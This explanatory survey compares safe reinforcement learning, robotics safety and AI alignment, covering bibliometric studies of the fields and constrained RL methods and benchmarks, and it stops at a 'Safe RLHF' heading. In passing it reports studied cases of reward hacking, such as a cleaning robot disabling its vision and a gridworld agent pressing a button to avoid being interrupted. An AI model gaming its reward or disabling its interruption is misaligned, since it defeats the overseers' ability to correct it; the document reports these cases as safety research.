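# Safe reinforcement learning, robotics safety and AI alignment: why the fields are separate and what connects them

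## Two research fields that study safe AI

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how machines can learn by trial and error without causing serious damage, either while they learn or once they are in use. It is closely related to control engineering and robotics, where the harm is usually physical, such as a car leaving its lane or a robot arm hitting a worker. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of it now concerns large language models, which have no body and act through text and software. Researchers in both fields use reinforcement learning and say they work on safety, but the two groups mostly publish separately.

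### A delivery robot in a corridor

Most of the vocabulary the fields share comes from reinforcement learning and can be explained with the example of a delivery robot in an office corridor. The robot is the *agent*. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, the weight of its parcel and where people are standing. At each moment the robot takes an *action*, such as braking or turning left. The *dynamics* describe how the state changes after each action. A heavy parcel changes the dynamics because it lengthens the stopping distance. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Control engineers call this a controller.

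A *reward function* gives the agent a number after every step. For example, the robot might earn 50 points for a delivery and lose one point for every second it takes. Training then searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this sum the return, and they call the states, actions, dynamics and reward together a Markov decision process.

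Now suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre away from anyone it passes. The designer could put this into the reward, with a penalty of 10 points for each close pass. But if a group of people is blocking the way and waiting for them would take 15 seconds, waiting loses 15 points and squeezing past loses only 10, so the best policy under that reward is to squeeze past. A larger penalty would fix this case, but the designer would have to know in advance how large to make it. A *constraint*, by contrast, is a limit that the agent must respect however much reward it could gain by breaking it.

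The reward and constraints together make up the *specification*, the statement of what the system should do or avoid. A specification can be wrong. For example, if a robot is rewarded for each parcel scan at the far door, it can earn reward by scanning the same parcel repeatedly, and limits on distance or speed would not prevent this.

### What the researchers study

Safe reinforcement learning starts from the problem that an agent learning by trial and error may try dangerous actions. A common exploration rule picks a random action some fraction of the time, and in the corridor that action may be full throttle with someone ahead. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define the subject as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints, during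 learning "and/or" deployment. This definition is broad enough to include both a method that crashes a thousand simulated robots during training and then behaves well in the building, and one that keeps to its limits from the first step.

Safety-critical control usually begins with a model of the system's dynamics. The engineer defines a region of acceptable states and designs a controller that keeps the system inside the region if it starts there. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as this property, which mathematicians call invariance. A proof of invariance covers every path from every starting point in the region, including those that nobody tested. But the proof depends on the accuracy of the model, so a proof that assumes dry floors may not hold on wet ones.

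Research on human-robot interaction safety deals with people who share a space with a machine and may touch it. Researchers measure forces, speeds and energies, and international standards set limits on them. *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) covers psychological as well as physical safety. Even physical safety is hard to define. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" if someone runs into it. They also observe that a robot could satisfy the standards by staying switched off, so a useful account of safety has to include getting the work done.

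Alignment researchers worry that the specification itself may be wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Finding out what people desire is part of the difficulty. As *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out, a person can express an intention clearly and still be misinformed, or intend something harmful. An office manager who asks for the fastest possible deliveries may not have thought about visitors who walk with a stick. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, therefore covers checking and governing systems as well as training them.

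The best-known training method in alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare alternative outputs from a model and mark the one they prefer. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, on these judgements to give higher scores to the kind of output people chose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model to produce outputs that score well. Nobody has to write the reward function by hand, but the score only approximates human judgement and can be wrong where the comparisons were sparse or mistaken.

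### From stability proofs to language models

Control theory is the oldest of these traditions, and its main concern has been stability, meaning whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling until the system reaches the target. Work on keeping systems within limits goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the condition under which a system never leaves a given set of states. If a smooth function h of the state is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, then under mild conditions the system stays in the set exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on that edge. In the corridor, h could be the gap to the nearest person minus half a metre, so a gap of exactly half a metre must not be shrinking. A heavy robot that starts to brake only at that point violates this condition, so the engineer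 has to keep the robot within a smaller set of states that leaves room for stopping.

Other mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's result around 1970, and researchers verifying computer-controlled systems seem to have found it again in the 2000s. Fields outside AI evidently overlook each other's work too. Ames and colleagues, who tell this history, argue that control theory nevertheless gave safety much less attention than stability.

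By 2015, safe reinforcement learning had many methods but no established way of classifying them. A survey that year by García and Fernández divided them by what they change. Some change the quantity that the agent maximises, for instance by adding a constraint or by using the worst case instead of the average. The others change only how the agent explores, using a teacher's demonstrations or a measure of risk. The survey uses an example from Heger (1994) to show how much the choice of quantity can matter. One policy has an average return of 311 and another of 310, leaving out a small term that they share. In the worst case, however, the first returns 44 and the second still returns 310. An agent that maximises the average picks the first policy, for an average gain of one point. Worst-case methods can be too cautious, though, and Gaskett (2003) found one extremely pessimistic when he tested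 it in a simulated world of cliffs.

A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, put the concerns of both fields on one agenda. The authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and their topic was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

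- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to judge which stray objects to throw away, though it can rarely ask their owners (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It brings habits from one workplace into another where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

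The designer wrote down the wrong objective in the vase and vision cases, but in the outlet case the objective may be correct, and the damage comes from how the robot learns.

Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their problems and referred readers to García and Fernández instead of reviewing it at length. They also suggested that reachability analysis, a control method for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure, might help against side effects and distributional shift. But they doubted that the older methods would scale. A programmer can hard-code a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, which works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Those conditions are unlikely to hold for an agent that runs a power grid. They praised the engineers who had formally verified the US federal aircraft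 collision avoidance system, but added that such work had rarely dealt with modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned a similar agenda into experiments. The team, at DeepMind, built small grid environments for eight problems, including safe exploration. Each environment has a reward function that the agent sees and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. The paper classifies a problem as one of robustness if the two functions agree and one of specification if they differ.

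One of the specification problems takes place in a warehouse corridor. An agent walks towards a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. On the way it crosses a tile that, half of the time, freezes it until the episode ends after 100 steps. The tile represents workers who need to switch the machine off to avoid a collision. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses this world and reports a return of 42 for the direct route without an interruption and 38 for the detour. An interrupted run ends at −100, so the direct route averages −29. Pressing the button therefore earns more visible reward on average, even though the designers did not want the agent to press it.

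The two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward well but did badly on the hidden measure. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had a way to infer an objective it could not observe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than that it is hard to solve. Safe reinforcement learning researchers still adopted the suite, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it among the field's benchmarks.

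Meanwhile, control and reinforcement learning had begun to move closer together. Researchers in both fields study how a machine should choose its next move. Control engineers choose an input to minimise a cost, and reinforcement learning researchers choose an action to maximise a reward. These are the same problem apart from a minus sign and the discounting. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) describe control as model-driven, with guarantees that hold under known conditions, and reinforcement learning as data-driven, more adaptable but without formal guarantees. They hoped to "shrink the gap" with a common vocabulary and shared simulated tests. By their estimate, the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand since García and Fernández's survey.

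The common vocabulary includes a scale of three safety levels. At the strongest level, the corridor robot keeps its half-metre distance at all times, provided the assumptions about its dynamics hold. At the middle level, it does so with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent. At the weakest level, the method only discourages close passes, through a penalty or (as is usual in constrained reinforcement learning) a cap on their expected total. Reinforcement learning methods without a model of the robot typically reach only the weakest level.

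Brunke and colleagues also tested methods from both traditions in simulation. In one test, a controller planned a small drone's flight using a model that overstated the drone's mass by half, and the drone quickly broke a position limit. A version that corrected the model using 80 seconds of flight data stayed within the limit. In another test, a learned policy balanced a pole on a moving cart. It broke the constraints on its own but satisfied them when a safety filter checked its commands, and the filter intervened mostly near the boundary. These are toy problems, and the authors say that most published methods had not been tested on much harder ones. They also warn that the assumptions behind the guarantees are hard to verify before a robot operates. Their framework allows the cost function to be partly unknown but assumes that a true one exists. Alignment researchers find that assumption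 more problematic than any other part of the framework.

Alignment research, meanwhile, was moving away from robots and gridworlds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI, applied RLHF to GPT-3, a large language model. Raters found the outputs of the resulting models, named InstructGPT, more appropriate, and the models followed explicit constraints in a request more reliably. (A constraint here is part of a written instruction, not a region of states.) The paper took its aim, to act in accordance with the user's intention, from work that Leike led in 2018, and its method from work that Paul Christiano, an author of "Concrete Problems", led in 2017. But the agent was now a text generator, and its "dynamics" included whatever a reader did with the text. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also runs the gridworlds as text for language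 models to play.

The 2016 cleaning robot example belonged to both fields, but within about six years they were working on different machines. The remaining questions are how separate the fields have since become in what they cite and where they publish, what each lacks that the other could supply, and whether a method developed for a robot arm still works on a chatbot, or the reverse.

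## What citation and co-authorship data show

No published study seems to have measured how often safe reinforcement learning and alignment researchers cite each other or write papers together. Several broader studies of AI safety research contain some indirect evidence. They use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and the links between them.

### How to measure the distance between two fields

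A clustering program can sort a large collection of papers into groups whose members are closely connected by citations. If papers on alignment and papers on safe control landed in different groups, their authors would probably be reading different literature. But such a program usually assigns each paper to only one group, even if both fields cite it heavily. Measuring how isolated the groups are therefore also requires counting the citations between them.

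Term co-occurrence analysis uses words instead of citations, grouping terms that often appear together in the same title or abstract. "Constraint" might be grouped with "controller", for example, and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) with "language model". This would show that few papers discuss both constraints and jailbreaks, but people who write about one may still read about the other.

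To study who works together, researchers draw a co-authorship network, in which a line connects any two people who have written a paper together. They label each person with a field and calculate the share of lines that join people with the same label. This share, called homophily, means little without the sizes of the groups. If people in two fields mixed at random, it would be about 50 per cent for fields of equal size, but 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, if one field had nine tenths of the people. Researchers therefore compare the real share with the shares they get after shuffling the labels.

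### Reward learning among the robots

The most relevant citation map comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which sorts the world's scientific literature into clusters. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched this map for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, and interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers its reward function from people instead of receiving one written by hand.

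A keyword search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read titles to cut the list to 13, then read a sample of abstracts and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. These eight held 15,197 papers, with about 6,150 in robustness clusters, 5,000 in interpretability clusters and 4,040 in reward-learning clusters.

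All three reward-learning clusters lay within human-robot interaction. The largest, with 2,252 papers, was mostly about robots that learn from demonstrations. The most cited work in the three clusters was a 2009 survey of that subject, followed by two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that might explain someone's behaviour. Reward learning is also the basis of RLHF, one of alignment's main techniques, so on this map alignment and robotics are not completely separate.

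Toner and Acharya were unsure how much of this work belonged to AI safety. Much of it seemed to have other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. They also give two estimates of the relevant share of a cluster of 1,352 papers, 81 per cent in the main text and 56 per cent in the appendix. The clusters date from before August 2021, when RLHF had not yet become a standard way to train language models, and a map drawn today might put much of the reward-learning literature elsewhere.

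Safe reinforcement learning is harder to find on the map. The search keywords included "safe exploration", "safety margin" and "fail-safe", but no terms for barrier functions, reachability or constrained reinforcement learning. The biggest robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. No cluster on safe exploration made the final list. Its absence may be mainly due to the search method. The rule that half of a cluster's papers must be about AI could easily exclude a cluster of mostly control engineering papers. Toner and Acharya also note that some reward-learning papers may be in a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning, which they would not have counted as safety research. The same could be true of safe reinforcement learning papers.

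Toner and Acharya found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in an additional cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI. It was the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Amodei and colleagues wrote their paper for machine learning researchers, but the clustering program grouped it with philosophy and futurism. This suggests that many of the people who cited it were writing about AI risk in general, though the evidence is weak because Toner and Acharya did not report how often the clusters cite one another.

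### Safe reinforcement learning in maps of words

Safe reinforcement learning is much easier to see in a map of terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383.

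The terms in these papers formed four clusters. One covered safe reinforcement learning, mostly how to control an agent under constraints in an uncertain environment. The others covered human and social concerns, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh noticed that the reinforcement learning cluster shared its main topics, such as stability and constraint satisfaction, with control theory. They took this as a reason to see AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering.

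On this view, safe reinforcement learning is a central part of AI safety. But it has its own cluster, which means its vocabulary is fairly distinct, so the map is compatible with a good deal of separation. The map also depends on which papers were selected. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out papers whose contribution was specific to one application, which would probably exclude a paper on a controller for a particular surgical robot. They also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers discuss much of their work. The excluded papers and posts may be the ones that interest the other field least, so the map may make the fields look closer than they are.

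Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's categories can also group work from different fields. They sorted the papers by type of risk, and "unsafe exploration" was the fifth most common of eight types. Their two examples of another type, "lack of control enforcement", were OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and a paper on imitation learning. Classifying the problems this way is reasonable, but it does not show that either research team had read the other's paper.

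Narrower search terms can miss most research on safe reinforcement learning. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and analysed 608 publications dated up to June 2025. Reinforcement learning was again one of the technical clusters. Yet Brunke and colleagues had estimated in 2021 that there were over a thousand publications on safe reinforcement learning alone. The two counts used different methods, but the gap suggests that much of the field uses neither phrase.

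An earlier count has a similar problem. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019. They searched for each topic separately, adjusting the searches until about 90 per cent of the results in a sample were relevant. They found that safe exploration and value alignment were both small but growing topics. But a paper on safe exploration had to contain the term "AI" to be included, and a paper on value alignment had to contain "artificial" and "ethics". The count would therefore miss an engineer who wrote only about "learning-based control". Juric and colleagues also gave up on counting verification, the part of AI safety closest to the proofs of control engineering, because they could not find a search that returned clean results. They did not count links between topics.

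ETO, a Georgetown project that publishes data on AI research, trained a classifier to identify AI safety papers. Its deliberately broad definition covers the monitoring and control of AI systems, verification, and systems that coordinate with people, so a paper on a learned robot controller could qualify without mentioning AI safety. ETO warns that no definition is widely accepted and that its numbers are estimates. Because this definition puts safe reinforcement learning and alignment in one field, researchers would have to look for the separation between them within that field.

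### The 83 per cent figure

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as unfair or unaccountable algorithms. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group.

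Even for safety and ethics, this figure probably overstates the divide. The same-field share was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both groups' shares but is counted only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the two percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so the overall share is 491 out of 591, or 83.1 per cent. This calculation assumes only two groups, but 51 per cent of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one field.

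Their other measures show a milder separation. Chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent if the field labels were random. But such chains connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were no easier to reach from within their own field than from safety. With chains of up to seven collaborations, the difference between pairs across the fields and pairs within them was no longer statistically significant.

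Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. After they shuffled the group labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The reliance on a few well-connected people is therefore mostly a property of the whole network.

None of these results can be extended to safe reinforcement learning and alignment. The twelve conferences cover machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, so the network omits control engineers who publish only at robotics or control conferences. The keywords are also a problem. Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety terms and list about 80 of them in an appendix. The listed terms include "reward hacking", "formal verification", "fail-safe" and "safety filters", but not "safe reinforcement learning", "safe exploration", "barrier function" or "reachability". The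 absence of "safe exploration" is surprising because it features in "Concrete Problems", which Roytburg and Miller describe as the source of the field's technical agenda.

The study could still include a safe reinforcement learning paper through a term such as "formal verification" or "validation", but it would then count the paper as AI safety, together with alignment. The language model was also instructed to exclude papers that merely apply AI in another domain, which might remove many papers about robots. The study therefore either misses safe reinforcement learning researchers or groups them with alignment researchers, so its 83.1 per cent figure doesn't measure the distance between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller add that co-authorship measures active collaboration, and that people who never write together may still influence each other's ideas.

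### Papers that cite both sides

Some reference lists draw on both fields. In their 2017 paper on gridworlds, Leike and colleagues cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, on superintelligence and corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off). They also cited the textbook *Essentials of Robust Control* and a paper on safe exploration with a statistical model called a Gaussian process.

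A more recent example is *Out of Control* (2025), which argues that alignment needs formal control theory. It cites alignment work on corrigibility and on learning from human preferences, as well as textbooks on adaptive control and model predictive control and a paper on shielding, which blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Juric and colleagues likewise list García and Fernández's survey as their reference on safe exploration.

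These examples show that some researchers know the main works on both sides, but the papers are not typical. *Out of Control* sets out to connect the fields, so it is expected to cite both, and safe exploration was part of Leike and colleagues' subject. Citing a textbook may show only that the author knows a subject exists.

### What a direct test would require

A direct test would start with two lists of papers, one for each field, compiled without relying on the phrase "AI safety". Researchers could choose well-known papers in each field, follow citations to and from them, and ask specialists to classify a sample without seeing the papers' references. "Concrete Problems" would be a poor starting point because it belongs to both fields. The lists would have to include papers from robotics and control conferences as well as preprints and posts from the alignment forums.

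The next step would be to count the citations from each list to the other and compare the counts with those expected by chance. A program can estimate the expected counts by shuffling who cites whom while keeping each paper's date, number of references and number of citations received the same. Suppose alignment papers made 10,000 citations to papers on the two lists, and 3,000 of these went to safe reinforcement learning papers after shuffling. If the real number were 300, alignment researchers would be citing safe reinforcement learning at a tenth of the rate expected by chance.

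That would show that the fields are separate, but not why. A paper on jailbreaks has little reason to cite a paper on robot arms, and any two specialised topics will score below chance. Comparing papers on similar problems would be more informative. For example, an alignment researcher might train a language model to be helpful while keeping a measure of harm below a limit, and a safe reinforcement learning researcher might train a robot to be fast while keeping its expected number of collisions below a limit. If papers like these cite each other much less often than equally similar papers within one field, researchers are probably overlooking relevant work. If the rates are about the same, the difference in subject matter is enough to explain the gap.

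Judging similarity would be the hardest part. Software that compares abstracts would miss pairs that describe the same idea in different words, so people who know both fields would have to check a sample by hand. Repeating the count for each year since 2016 would also show whether researchers in the two fields began citing each other less when alignment researchers turned to language models, or had seldom cited each other even when both groups were writing about robots.

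## Constrained reinforcement learning, from robots to language models

Limiting a robot's collisions and limiting a language model's harm can be the same mathematical problem. Researchers in both fields call it a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. The book was written for neither field, and its publisher, Routledge, says it is about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, which are typical concerns in communication networks.

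### A limit on the average

A CMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a cost function and a limit. The cost function works like the reward function and gives a number after every step, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward under a policy π, J_C(π) for the expected total cost, and d for the limit. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

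Suppose the delivery robot can take two routes. The fast one earns 10 per trip and causes 0.4 collisions on average, and the slow one earns 6 and causes none. The limit is 0.1 collisions per trip on average. If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips, it earns an average of 6 + 4p and causes an average of 0.4p collisions per trip. To stay within the limit, p can be at most 0.25, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 7 per trip on average.

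Over 1,000 trips, this robot would go fast 250 times and cause about 100 collisions, which is exactly what its constraint allows. A constraint on the average permits a certain number of collisions, and the best policy causes that many. The slow trips do not protect someone standing on the fast route on a day when the robot takes it, because the expected number of collisions on that trip is still 0.4.

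In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention stricter limits, some that apply in each state separately and others on the average cost of the worst outcomes. If the worst tenth of the robot's trips had to average at most 0.1 collisions, it could take the fast route on only one trip in 40 (assuming no trip has more than one collision), and its average earnings would drop to 6.1. But a cap on the expected total is still the most widely used constraint in safe reinforcement learning, as Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues note in *CRAX* (2026).

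### How the multiplier works

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the constraint into a fine and adjust the fine during training. The mathematical form of this is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that is never negative. In the example it is the fine for each collision. If λ stays fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises J_R − λJ_C. That is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step, and any standard algorithm can work on it. (Some people conclude that a constraint is only an objective in disguise.)

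This solves the original problem because λ is, in effect, set by an opponent who sees the policy and then makes L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_C − d is positive and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit.

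In practice, algorithms reverse the order, first searching for the best policy at a given λ and then for the λ that makes the resulting L lowest. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that under suitable conditions the two orders give the same value. In the example, always going fast gives L = 10 − 0.3λ and always going slowly gives L = 6 + 0.1λ. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 10, where the lines cross and both equal 7, matching the answer above.

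The multiplier is also an exchange rate. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would raise the robot's earnings from 7 to 7.1, or 10 for each extra collision. With any fine below 10 the robot would always go fast, and with any fine above 10 it would always go slowly. At exactly 10 it has no preference. No fixed fine would reliably produce the right mixture, so the training process has to find the balance by measuring the cost and correcting λ. After each round of training it sets

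λ_new = max(0, λ_old + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. Suppose α is 10 and λ starts at 0. The robot goes fast and exceeds the limit by 0.3, so λ rises by 3. It rises through 3, 6 and 9 while the robot continues to go fast. At 12 the slow route becomes better, the robot causes no collisions, and λ falls by 1 per round. From then on the robot repeats a cycle of one fast round and three slow ones, so it takes the fast route in a quarter of the rounds.

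OpenAI's post *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of tests of the same name, explains the benefit of constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for trips and is fined for collisions. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm works out the fine needed to meet it.

The example also shows that the method doesn't reliably keep the robot within the limit. In the first four rounds, the delivery robot caused four times as many collisions as the limit allowed because λ was still too low. After that, it alternated between exceeding the limit and staying below it, so only the average came out right. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually but have similar trouble. Most of the algorithms compared in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) struggled to find a consistently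 safe policy, which the paper attributes to oscillation near the limit.

### Staying within the limit during training

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every policy during training within the constraint, not only the final one. At each update, CPO considers only policies that behave much like the current one. It uses data from the current policy to estimate their reward and cost, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. This involves calculating a new multiplier from scratch each time, rather than gradually adjusting the old one. If none of these policies appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost.

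Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted average difference between the two policies, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in any one state. The last factor can be very large. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400 times ε. The proof is also about an idealised update, which the working algorithm only approximates. To leave a margin for error, the team added to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon.

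In the original experiments, simulated robots ran in circles or gathered apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, whereas the method with a gradually adjusted multiplier often overshot or undershot it. A four-legged robot trained with the gradual method roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Fixed penalties were worse on the same task. A robot trained with a penalty of 1 incurred huge costs, and one trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

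Safety Gym has 18 constrained environments in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot incurs a cost for entering a hazard zone, for instance, or touching a fragile vase. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe path. Ray and colleagues (including Achiam) compared CPO with two algorithms that used an adjustable multiplier, scaling the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint, scored 1 on each measure. CPO scored 0.78 for reward and 0.59 for excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a multiplier, scored 0.24 for reward and 0.03 for excess cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.33 and 0.02. These findings overturned the earlier result, and OpenAI called the multiplier methods "surprisingly better than CPO". But the multiplier methods were not a great success either, because they gave up most of PPO's reward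 to reduce the excess cost.

Ray and colleagues also recommended counting every unsafe event throughout training. By that count, PPO-Lagrangian still had about a quarter as many unsafe events as unconstrained PPO.

Another approach is to block dangerous actions directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build a shield, a kind of safety filter, automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, such as "never enter a doorway while someone is in it". Building the shield requires the rules and a simplified model of the environment, but no knowledge of how the learning algorithm works. In most of the experiments, the shield also improved learning. Control engineers build similar filters from worst-case safe sets. However, someone must already know, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe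 in which situations. With that knowledge, a shield could make the delivery robot slow down whenever it was about to hit someone, instead of only limiting its average number of collisions.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), other researchers have since taken over OpenAI's tests and extended them as Safety Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology built a faster benchmark, CRAX, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods and unconstrained PPO for 500 million steps. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25, so an agent could touch hazards in every episode and still pass. At each level of a task, the safe method that earned the most reward won.

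| Method | How it treats the cost | Safe on easiest level | Safe on hardest level | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 88% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier with a standard feedback controller | 100% | 88% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 38% | 12% | 1 |
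| P3O | Raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the limit | 62% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 75% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between improving reward and reducing cost | 75% | 38% | 3 |

The fixed penalty did well on the easiest tasks and badly on the hardest, which supports the case for a multiplier. PPOLag, the same combination as OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian, was the only method that met every limit on the two harder levels, but it seldom earned the most reward, the same trade-off that Ray and colleagues found in 2019.

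The final scores leave out a good deal of unsafe behaviour during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for four of the methods on the easiest level. P3O, which won the most tasks overall, learned quickly but exceeded the cost limit most on almost every task. When it trained a humanoid robot to keep to a speed limit, its average cost over all of training was more than double the allowed amount. Three of the four methods exceeded the cost limit during training on that task, although all four met it by the end. On two navigation tasks, every method exceeded the limit noticeably because the agent had to find out what was unsafe before it could avoid it.

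The tasks were harder to learn from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without a constraint. On the other three, agents got less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

The ranking in the table is not very reliable. Changing one general PPO setting, unrelated to safety, raised the reward of three methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also repeated runs from different random starting points, or seeds. The uncertainty in a final score was about 40 per cent either way with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. OpenAI's 2019 comparison used three seeds per environment, though it averaged over 18 environments, which should have removed some of the noise.

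Methods that use a model of the robot or its surroundings seem to do better during training. *CAPSULE* (2026) learns a model of the dynamics from existing data and uses it to adjust the agent's actions. On a one-legged hopping robot, it had the fewest violations of the methods compared, and TRPO-Lagrangian had the most. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the good results for multipliers in CRAX, because the hopping robot trained for only a million steps and the comparison counted violations during training, when a multiplier may still be too low.

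According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), even an approximate safety filter can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training and still match the reward of constrained methods, provided it permits enough actions. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), ordinary PPO broke its constraints in 4.6 per cent of training episodes, while an agent that used predictions to stop before reaching danger never did. That agent stopped many episodes early at the start of training, but its cautious estimates also left it less space to explore, so it still learned faster than an agent shielded with exact information about where the danger was.

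### Safe RLHF

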